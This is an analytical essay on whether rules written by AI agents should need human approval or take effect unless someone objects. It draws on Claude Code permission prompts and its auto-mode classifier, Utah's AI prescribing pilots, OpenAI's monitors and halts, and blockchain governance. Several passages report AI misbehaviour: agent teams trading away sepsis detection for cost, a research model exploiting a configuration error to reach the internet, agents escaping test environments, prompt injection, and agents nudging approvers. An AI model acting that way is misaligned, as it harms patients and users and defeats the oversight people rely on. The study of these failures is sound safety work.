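If people can't read every rule, AI agents might read them and object or approve on people's behalf. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about how responsibly agents do this in groups. For each of five of Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on that model. They usually ran each arrangement about 30 times.

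In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on the test data. The task tested how many missed cases the agents would accept to save money.

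Teams accepted many more missed sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's good behaviour when working alone, or in one team task, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a different team task.

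Requiring approval did not reliably help. In some teams, a programmer couldn't finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by dedicated reviewers, by other programmers, and by the manager. They also tried each version with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these versions closed the gap on the sepsis task, and the results on the recommender were inconsistent.

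Another arrangement worked somewhat like a fire alarm, requiring any programmer who noticed a safety problem to report it to the manager. It did no better, and many problems went unnoticed. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete system on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some treated it as outside their assignment. That can be sensible for an agent told to do one job, but it leaves nobody checking how the parts work together. Delegated rules can have the same weakness, since two rules that are harmless separately may do damage in combination.

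These three behaviours appear to explain most of the gap on the sepsis task. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only about 4 points more after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model classified the behaviour from transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each judgement, but it knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

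Making one agent responsible helped most. The manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task with every model. They also worked on the recommender, except with one model, where they closed only part of the gap. Naming a safety lead without the document worked less consistently. The document alone had modest effects, apparently by making agents more cautious rather than by making them test more.

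In a separate arrangement, the researchers told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem, wherever it arose. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, though giving one agent a similar responsibility usually came much closer. The human experiments in which one person could respond at a lower cost than the others are consistent with this. A panel of ten AI reviewers may therefore work better if one of them has the job of testing how new rules interact than if all ten have a general duty to object.

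However, the safety lead could repair the work as well as reject it, while most reviewers of delegated rules can't amend them. An AI reviewer limited to yes or no might achieve less. The agents also shared a model and a goal, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a reviewer built on a different model faced an agent body that wanted its rules adopted.

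## Approval and objection in working AI systems and blockchain organisations

People already supervise software under both defaults, though they seldom review rules and mostly review actions, such as a coding agent's request to delete a file or a prescribing system's proposal of a cream for a patient. Missing a bad rule usually does more harm than missing a bad action, because an action happens once, while a rule applies to everything it covers until someone repeals it. But software proposes millions of actions, so researchers can measure reviewers' attention far better than they can from legislative records.

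### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Before August 2026, it by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, and did not proceed until the user answered.

Users almost always approved Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. However, users rejected 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude can present before it starts a task. A plan is the nearest thing in Claude Code to a delegated rule, since one decision settles how the agent will approach many later steps. People can evidently say no when they have something substantial to read. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another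 approach, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they catch the dangerous ones.

The high acceptance rate for commands could mean that Claude proposes good ones, that users have come to trust it, or that they have stopped reading them. A user who approves 970 of 1,000 commands has a 97% acceptance rate regardless of how many were unwanted. If the 30 refused commands were the only unwanted ones, the review worked perfectly, but if another 170 were also unwanted, it mostly failed.

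To separate these explanations, Anthropic ran the kind of test suggested earlier for the marketplace board, planting a known bad item among the real ones, with 1,053 paid testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that checks commands automatically, which blocked 89% of them. The overlap between the two follows from the published counts:

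| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both, so a second reviewer added less protection than expected from its own catch rate.

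The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence so far of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use the automatic check produce about 25% more code changes. Developers protecting their own files might also do better than testers with nothing to lose. But even if they were three times as good at catching dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59% of them. The marketplace example assumed that the board catches 80% of the bad rules it reads. That may be reasonable for a board reading 40 rules with care, but it would be far too optimistic for one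 clicking through 200.

### Users who wrote their own exceptions

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

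These exceptions are rules that the reviewers wrote themselves. To avoid approving harmless commands one at a time, users approved whole categories that included commands they would never see. Idaho's legislators did something similar when they renewed the state's entire code in one vote. Requiring too many approvals can therefore lead reviewers to delegate more broadly than anyone intended.

More experienced users also rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users interrupted Claude more often too, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

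Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would amount to moving from an approval requirement to an objection window. This interpretation fits both trends, but people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, and they may give it harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary management, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

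Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and the damage can be undone. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it does so more often than people interrupt it. This saves the user's attention for difficult cases. But because the agent decides which cases are difficult, much as the REINS bill would let the executive classify its own rules, it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

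### Replacing the prompts with an automatic check

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run, and those it allows go ahead without a prompt. Actions that used to wait for the user's approval can now run if the user does nothing. The classifier must still approve each action it checks, so the approval requirement has moved from a person to software.

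The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Without them, the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from, but including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made it worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's instructions. Most reviewers of delegated rules, by contrast, depend heavily on the delegate's account of what a rule does.

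If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again, or the program shuts down if no user is present. A delegate whose proposals are repeatedly rejected can thus lose its freedom as well as the individual proposals.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission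 to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer of delegated rules can make the same mistake by treating a broad grant of power as consent to everything a delegate does with it. The UK courts corrected one such reading when they quashed the public order regulations.

Auto mode also had better results in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

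Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation requests make people careless but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the main test. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the extra checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

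Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. He sorts actions by who would be harmed by a mistake.

### Staged review of prescriptions in Utah

Claude Code's users loosen supervision whenever they like. Utah has written the loosening into a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the review has three stages:

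- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The review covers the system's actions, which at first require approval. Later they get a weaker check than an objection window, because the patient may already be using the treatment when a doctor reviews the decision. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm done before a late correction.

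The early stages can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. If they find none among 500, it could be about 0.6%. Each figure is the highest error rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of finding no errors, assuming that physicians notice every error. They may not, because physicians who approve many acne creams in a row may tire, much as developers do.

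Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find rare problems. Suppose the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a doctor checked 50. The doctor would have about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in a given week. Over time, the doctor could estimate the error rate, but would correct few of the wrong prescriptions.

Changes to the system's operating rules always require approval. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow a safety protocol, and any amendment must be in writing and signed by all the parties, including the state's licensing division. The company cannot use the permission for services outside the protocol. The agreement lapses after 12 months unless it is extended. Utah therefore relaxes its control over each prescription but keeps a veto over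 changes to the rules for prescribing. The agreement expressly denies endorsing the technology, so it doesn't make the state a guarantor.

Utah already had a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Accounts differ on the checks used in its first stage. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

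The pilot covers 192 drugs. If the count of 250 applied to patients overall, and each patient renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of 1.3 cases per drug before the system worked without advance approval, and might see none for some drugs. Counting separately for each class avoids much of this problem. Separate counts would also help any reviewer that relaxes supervision after a run of good results, since 250 sound refund rules are weak evidence of how well a delegate will write its first privacy rule.

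In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a flawed model for regulation and warns against treating refills as a modest first step. Similar pilots are due to follow.

### Reviews and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI combines an approval requirement with a standing power to object. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The reviewers approve an action, moving one model to the next stage, though this has much larger consequences than a shell command.

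Between reviews, the model keeps working unless a person or an automated system stops it. Monitors track everything that OpenAI's most advanced research models do. If one of them gets online, its work stops automatically and the security team receives a warning. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which could be much longer.

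Under OpenAI's arrangement, output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, so losing the ability to object has the same effect as objecting. The legislative procedures mostly leave open what happens when the reviewer is unable to object. If the marketplace's complaints system broke, an ordinary objection window would keep running and rules would take effect with nobody able to stop them.

Both parts of the system have had visible effects. OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. But the monitors caught the model only after it had got out, and a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had already shown that isolated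 computing environments were not enough. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes by its agents from testing environments.

OpenAI reviews its own products under its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it published in April 2025. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Leaders who gain from a release are in a position somewhat like that of UK ministers. A held-back model shows that the review can delay a release, but outsiders can't tell how many models a more independent reviewer would have stopped.

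OpenAI has also proposed requiring approval earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Without that documentation, the run would stop, though OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments from evidence.

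### Optimistic governance on blockchains

Some organisations run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and let holders of a digital token vote on how to spend money or change the software. Many struggle to get enough people to vote on routine business. "Optimistic" governance addresses this with an objection window, in which a proposal is accepted unless enough token holders object. Software then carries out the result.

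Lido, an organisation whose software pools cryptocurrency deposits, introduced an objection-window system called Easy Track in 2021. In its original design, an authorised committee or operator started a motion, and token holders had 72 hours to object. The motion failed if holders of 0.5% of all Lido tokens, or five million out of one billion, objected. An ordinary Lido vote needed at least 50 million tokens in favour, as well as a majority of those voting. Under Easy Track, routine motions could therefore easily pass unnoticed, but a small minority could also stop them.

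The threshold favours large holders. Someone with five million tokens can block a motion alone, but it takes 5,000 people with 1,000 tokens each to do the same, and each of them must notice the motion and pay a fee to object. As with marketplace harms spread thinly across many people, few would bother to object to a small payment to the wrong recipient.

Most Easy Track motions are actions, such as paying a grant or raising the limit on how many deposits an operator can handle. Token holders decide by ordinary vote which kinds of motion may use the system, so they approve the rule first and then wait to see whether anyone objects to its use. Utah divides control in a similar way. Lido still sends larger questions to its members. In November 2026 these included whether to adopt a lending system and whether to give a committee a wider role in penalty matters, according to EconoTimes' *Lido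 DAO Vote #207 Puts Lido Lend Adoption Before Members* (2026). The committee proposal concerns a rule, since it would change what the committee may do in future cases.

Requiring a vote does not guarantee that voters understand the proposal. In May 2023 an attacker took over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the source of cryptocurrency payments, through a proposal that token holders had approved. The attacker said it used the same logic as an earlier proposal, but its code contained an extra function. After the vote, the attacker used that function to replace the code and award themselves 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 legitimate ones. The proposal was both an action and a change to the rules, because it altered who could make every later decision. An objection window would have helped only if someone had read the code instead of relying on the description.

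### Government rules drafted with AI

AI systems already help to write and cut public rules, though officials still sign the changes. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a tool built by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. An internal presentation proposed using it to review about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate about half of them. The tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. One lawyer spending an hour on each section would need about 27 working weeks to check them all. An employee of the housing department told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times.

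ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. These are the closest working examples to an agent body, but the AI only proposes text and has no power to make a rule.

Federal publication rules require an authorised official to sign a regulation before it can appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An AI-drafted regulation or repeal therefore needs approval from a person in the executive branch before it reaches the usual objection window in Congress.

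If the official approves the draft without checking it, public comments may still catch its mistakes. But in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to do so without seeking comments where they could rely on a legal exception for "good cause". For those repeals, an error in an AI's reading of the law could reach the official without anyone outside the government having seen it.

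## Which default suits rules written by AI agents

AI tools draft regulations for US departments, but an official still has to sign them before they take effect. Researchers have begun to design bodies of AI agents that could make binding rules themselves, and some have built small ones in simulation. Many of these designs leave open what happens to a rule when the people in charge do nothing.

### What the proposals say about human approval

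*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest approval requirement. It describes a Google Cloud framework for correcting an AI agent's mistakes, with invoice processing as the working example. An expert explains what went wrong, a second agent drafts a correction rule, and software tests the rule's form and its effect on other cases. The rule goes into use only if the expert approves it. Several people must approve changes to the "constitution", the written business rules behind the whole system. Experts can probably keep up with approvals because the agent drafts rules only when they ask for them. But this also makes their approval less independent, since they are judging rules they requested.

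*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the constitutional clauses that agents produce as drafts for people to refine, so the agents never hold rule-making power.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes giving agents much more authority, in a blockchain economy where agents with different owners write the rules for their joint work. A proposal needs five sponsors, and 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Software then checks the result against a constitution that only people can change, including whether it stays within budget. A rule that passes takes effect without human approval or a pause for people to object. Afterwards, a human panel can freeze operations, penalise an agent's owner or amend the constitution. As under an objection window, a rule stands if nobody objects, but people have to catch any problem after the rule takes effect.

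Ruan and Zhang require human approval for some actions. A human panel must agree before frozen work restarts, and a person must accept certain finished work, such as a strategy document, before dependent tasks begin. Utah and Lido do roughly the opposite, requiring approval for the rules and giving routine actions a lighter check. Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment replaces the human panel with software that follows fixed decision rules, so it can't show whether people would keep up with the approvals.

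In some simulations, agents govern themselves entirely. In *Emergence World* (2026), a proposal that wins 70% of the agents' votes goes to an AI administrator, which can then amend the constitution or create or remove an agent. *Internal vs. External* (2026) lets agents adopt amendments by simple majority. Self-government is reasonable when the rules bind nobody outside the simulation, but these designs don't show how humans could control the rules agents write.

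Other proposals call for human involvement but don't specify what happens if the human doesn't respond. For moderate-risk tasks, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI propose decisions under mandatory human supervision, which could mean that a supervisor must approve each decision or can only stop it. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes "human-in-the-loop governance" as the norms for software-writing agents change, which is also compatible with either default.

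*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) comes closer by separating the authority to propose a new constraint on agents from the authority to put it into use. A proposed constraint must first pass verification and admission, but an automated test could handle both without a person. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a "governance graph" that defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry costs, and how to record and review evidence. Someone will eventually need to change the graph, and those elements don't settle what happens to a change nobody reviews.

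### The case for requiring approval

The argument for requiring approval starts from how fast AI agents can write. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that they can already generate legislation and even constitutions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe agents trading and coordinating too fast for humans to oversee directly. Agents do seem able to write rules quickly, but whoever sets up an agent body doesn't have to let it issue rules as fast as it can draft them. The marketplace's 200 rules a month are partly a choice by whoever set it up.

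The next premise is that silence carries no information when nobody has time to read. This is nearly true in the marketplace, where 5% of rules are bad before review. Under an objection window with random reading, 8.4 of the 198.4 rules that survive each month are bad, or 4.2%, so a rule's survival barely changes the odds that it is bad. But if complaints brought every bad rule to the board, only 2 of the 192 survivors would be bad, about 1%. Silence can therefore be informative even when the board reads very little, provided that someone else reads the rules.

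The argument also relies on some bad rules being impossible to undo. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which harmful rules spread among AI agents through an editable "constitution" file, and about half of the downstream agents complied. Correcting the file would stop further damage but wouldn't recall a message an agent had already sent. A rule that weakens the board's power to intervene is even harder to reverse, as the attack on Tornado Cash showed.

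This is the strongest premise, but it supports requiring approval only for rules that could do lasting harm, such as privacy rules. Even for those, approval protects users only if the board judges what it approves, and reading the text may not be enough. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which AI agents write laws as code, preview the effects in a test run, and vote. The same law exiling a member passed 8% of the time when the preview immediately showed who would be exiled, and 55% of the time when the removal was to come in a future crisis. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap, though most of them described the removal in their own words.

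Approving the exile wasn't necessarily a mistake, because removing a member can save the others when there isn't enough food. But such a decision shouldn't depend so heavily on whether the preview shows the victim. The voters were AI agents, and people might respond differently, but a board that relied on AI reviewers would be wise to have each rule tested under bad conditions as well as ordinary ones.

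The agent body may also write the summary that the board reads. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that agents might subtly nudge users towards approving requests. The board could ask someone to examine each rule without the agent body's explanation, as Anthropic does with its command classifier. A large volume of rules is harder to deal with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that a highly capable system might overwhelm the people checking its actions. The board would then have to choose between approving rules without proper review and letting a backlog grow.

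Finally, an approval requirement makes it more attractive for agents to govern without submitting rules. Under strict approval, four-fifths of good rules fail without being read, but a convention that agents never submit can take effect at once.

Agents can bypass review without planning to. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes norms that emerge among agents as shared expectations that nobody has formalised. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents' bargaining to help establish conventions, mostly through exchanges that no person sees. If every selling agent refuses refunds after seven days, buyers face a seven-day rule whether or not anyone wrote it down. Requiring the agent body to submit every binding instruction wouldn't catch this rule, because there is no instruction to submit. The board would have to look for such rules in the trading records.

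### The case for an objection window

Speed is also an argument for objection windows. If a new scam appears on Monday, a rule that blocks it is far more useful on Tuesday than a month later. Under an objection window without a standstill, the agent body can put that rule into effect the same day the scam appears.

Faster trading increases the losses from both delaying good rules and adopting bad ones. If the agents trade ten times as much, the harm H from a bad rule and the benefit B from a good one both grow roughly tenfold. Their ratio stays the same, so the case for or against blocking unread rules does not change. Quick detection of bad rules does favour an objection window, because it reduces H without changing B.

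An objection window also lets the board save its attention for disputed rules, provided that someone else reads the proposed rules. Making a particular party responsible for this makes it more likely to happen. Eleven of the blockchain protocols studied in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) name a veto authority to cancel malicious or faulty proposals before software carries them out.

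Naming an objector avoids the volunteer's dilemma, but it centralises power because the authority can cancel any proposal, including good ones. The marketplace could limit that danger by naming a user advocate who could refer a rule to the board but not cancel it. The advocate would need enough time and software to read all 200 rules, or they would become the new bottleneck.

The most serious weakness of an objection window is that someone has to notice the harm before it closes. A rule that lets sellers cancel orders during a shortage would look harmless in an ordinary month, and a 30-day window could close long before the first shortage. The deferred exile law in Rehm's fishery had the same structure. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues more generally that the usual model, which defines rules in advance and assigns responsibility after the outcome, evolved for systems that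 act more slowly than human institutions.

The board could open a second objection window when a dormant clause first applies. Users would have real cases to complain about, and the rest of the rule would stay settled. This is narrower than letting the board reopen any old decision, as Congress has done with federal land plans. But if sellers cancelled 10,000 orders on the first day of a shortage, the second window would mainly protect later buyers.

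### Approval for high-impact rules only

Since neither argument covers all 200 rules, the board could require approval for rules that might do lasting harm and use an objection window for the others. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a test for separating the two groups. A rule belongs in the protected group if the worst harm from letting the parties present change it exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The first kind of harm typically falls on people who are absent or will arrive later. In his example of agents that manage buildings, a tenant's agent can relax the permitted temperature range by up to one degree, but a harder-to-change rule sets the limits of that power.

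On this test, marketplace rules about personal data or the board's own powers would need approval, while most refund rules would not. Suppose 20 of the 200 monthly rules are high-impact and 180 are minor, and that on average 1 of the high-impact rules and 9 of the minor ones are bad. The board still reads 40 rules a month and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads.

| Design | Bad high-impact rules in force | Bad minor rules in force | Total |
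|---|---|---|---|
| Objection window for all, board reads 40 at random | 0.84 | 7.56 | 8.4 |
| Approval for the 20 high-impact rules, board reads them all | 0.20 | 8.20 | 8.4 |
| Same, but agent body labels half of the 20 as minor at random | 0.54 | 7.86 | 8.4 |
| Same, but the mislabelled half always contains the bad rule | 0.87 | 7.86 | 8.7 |

If the board picks rules to read at random, the bad high-impact rule has the same 84% chance of surviving as any other bad rule. If the board reads all 20 high-impact rules, that chance falls to 20%. The board then has 20 readings left for the minor rules and, on average, stops 0.8 bad rules out of 9.

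Tiering leaves the total number of bad rules unchanged, because bad rules are equally common in both groups and the board reads 40 rules either way. It results in 0.64 fewer bad high-impact rules and 0.64 more bad minor ones. This is an improvement if the labels are right, since a high-impact rule by definition can do more harm.

The improvement in the table comes from reading the high-impact rules first, which the board could also do under an objection window. Approval adds protection when the board fails to read them. Suppose the board can't meet for a month. Under an objection window, all 20 high-impact rules take effect, including the bad one. Under an approval requirement, they are on hold until the following month, when the board has 40 to read, exactly its capacity. It would read no minor rules that month, but it would clear the queue. A board that had to approve all 200 rules could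 never catch up.

The design depends heavily on honest labels. If the agent body mislabels half of the high-impact rules as minor, the board reads the 10 still labelled high-impact and has 30 readings left for the 190 labelled minor. On average, 0.1 bad high-impact rules survive in the first group and about 0.44 in the second, for a total of 0.54. If the agent body knows which rule the board would dislike and always labels it minor, an average of 0.87 survive, slightly more than if the board had ignored the labels and read at random.

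Someone other than the agent body should therefore classify the rules. Several US states provided for outside checks on agencies' cost estimates, evidently because they had the same worry. If an independent checker identifies 90% of high-impact rules and wrongly flags 10% of minor ones, the board has 36 rules to approve and can read 4 others, and about 0.28 bad high-impact rules remain in force. If a more cautious checker wrongly flags 20% of minor rules, the board has 54 to approve, which is more than it can read and brings back the overload that tiering was meant to prevent.

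The checker could apply a fixed test, such as whether a rule mentions personal data, or use its judgement. *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes the trade-off in general terms: people can rely on a rigid mechanism to follow its own rules, while a decision-maker, human or machine, can take context into account. The agent body would find it hard to dispute the result of a fixed test, but could easily word a rule to avoid triggering it. An AI checker might recognise that a rule about "delivery preferences" reveals where buyers live, though it could miss the same problems as the agent body if both ran on the same model.

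Judging rules one at a time also misses harm that builds up. Ghoroghi notes that each command an agent has permission to carry out can use up some of a building's spare heat or electrical capacity, leaving less for later requests. Similarly, ten minor rules might each let sellers share one detail about a buyer, and together those details might identify the buyer. The checker would need to see the related rules already in force, just as the Senate's REINS bill would require agencies to list related actions.

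### Limiting how many rules the agent body can make

The board could instead limit the agent body to 40 rules a month, the number the board can read. If 5% were still bad, 0.4 bad rules would take effect each month, the same as under strict approval. The marketplace would again go without 160 rules, but the agent body could submit the 40 it considered most useful, so chance would not decide which ones were read. The default would matter much less, because the board would read every rule.

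The limit has to be on how much the board must read, though, not just on the number of rules. An agent body restricted to 40 rules could put five changes in each one. A limit on each agent might not help either. *Internal vs. External* allows each agent two proposals per round, and under that limit 100 agents could still submit 200 rules. A limit on total length would be harder to get around, but a short amendment can change the meaning of a long rule, so the board would sometimes need to read more than the agent body submitted.

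It is also hard to decide whether the limit should cover repeals. Counting them would discourage the agent body from removing bad rules. Exempting them would let it remove protections before anyone had time to consider the repeals. The Senate's REINS bill would similarly exempt most deregulation from approval.

### Letting one objection trigger a vote

Under another design, a rule takes effect after an objection window unless someone objects, in which case it needs the board's approval. A single affected user can therefore block a rule until the board approves it, and the board only has to vote on disputed rules. Australia's disallowance procedure is similar.

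This design also changes what happens when objectors flood the board. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that autonomous agents may learn to flood communication channels to get ahead of others. Under an ordinary objection window, an agent that objects to everything helps bad rules take effect. Under this design, it could force every rule to need approval, so that 160 unread rules would fail every month. A seller who profits from the existing rules would have a reason to try this.

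Requiring more objectors would make this harder. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to, including how much power minorities should have to block them. Under the measure they favour, a minority's power to block an option depends on how much approval that option has. In the marketplace, this would mean that a popular rule needs more objectors than an unpopular one to force a vote.

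That would protect useful rules from a lone obstructive seller. But approval would be a poor guide if users hadn't read the rule, and a popular rule can still seriously harm a few people. The board might let one person trigger a vote by producing evidence of serious harm and require larger numbers otherwise. It would also have to count owners rather than agents, since one company could run thousands of agents. Ruan and Zhang's system would help because it ties every agent to a responsible person.

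### Delay, expiry and emergencies

A standstill gives objectors time to act before a rule can hurt anyone, which makes it especially useful for rules that can't be undone. It doesn't help if nobody reads the rule. If most complaints arrive on the last day, the board has no time to investigate, so a late complaint backed by evidence should extend the standstill. The countdown should pause while the complaints system is down.

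Agents might also follow a notified rule before it takes effect. Some federal judges applied the new rules of evidence while Congress was still considering them, and software that learns from published drafts could do the same on a much larger scale. The board would need to check agents' behaviour during the standstill as well as afterwards.

Expiry would force the board to reconsider old rules, but its workload would grow each year. If every high-impact rule lapsed after a year, the board would have to consider about 39 a month in the second year (20 new rules and 19 renewals), which is almost its entire capacity. In the third year it would face about 58 a month, because rules it had already renewed would come up again. Longer terms or fewer high-impact rules would only postpone the problem unless the agent body also retired old rules.

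If a renewal is missed, the marketplace could fall back on a short set of rules written by people, such as a full refund within 14 days, to avoid a gap like the one Idaho faced in 2019. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar fallback for devices that would enforce rules on AI chips. When its current rules expired, a device could revert to a more restrictive baseline.

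The baseline would have to be tolerable for long periods, since anyone who preferred it would gain by delaying a renewal. The hardware proposal has the same problem, because its baseline could prevent chips from being used to develop more advanced AI, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of that work indefinitely.

The agent body will sometimes need to act before the board can meet. It could put an emergency rule into force that would lapse after 72 hours unless the board approved it. To stop emergencies from becoming routine, the board could forbid the agent body from reissuing a lapsed rule, much as Idaho has restricted the reuse of temporary rules. But at 1,000 trades an hour, a bad emergency rule would still govern 72,000 trades before it lapsed.

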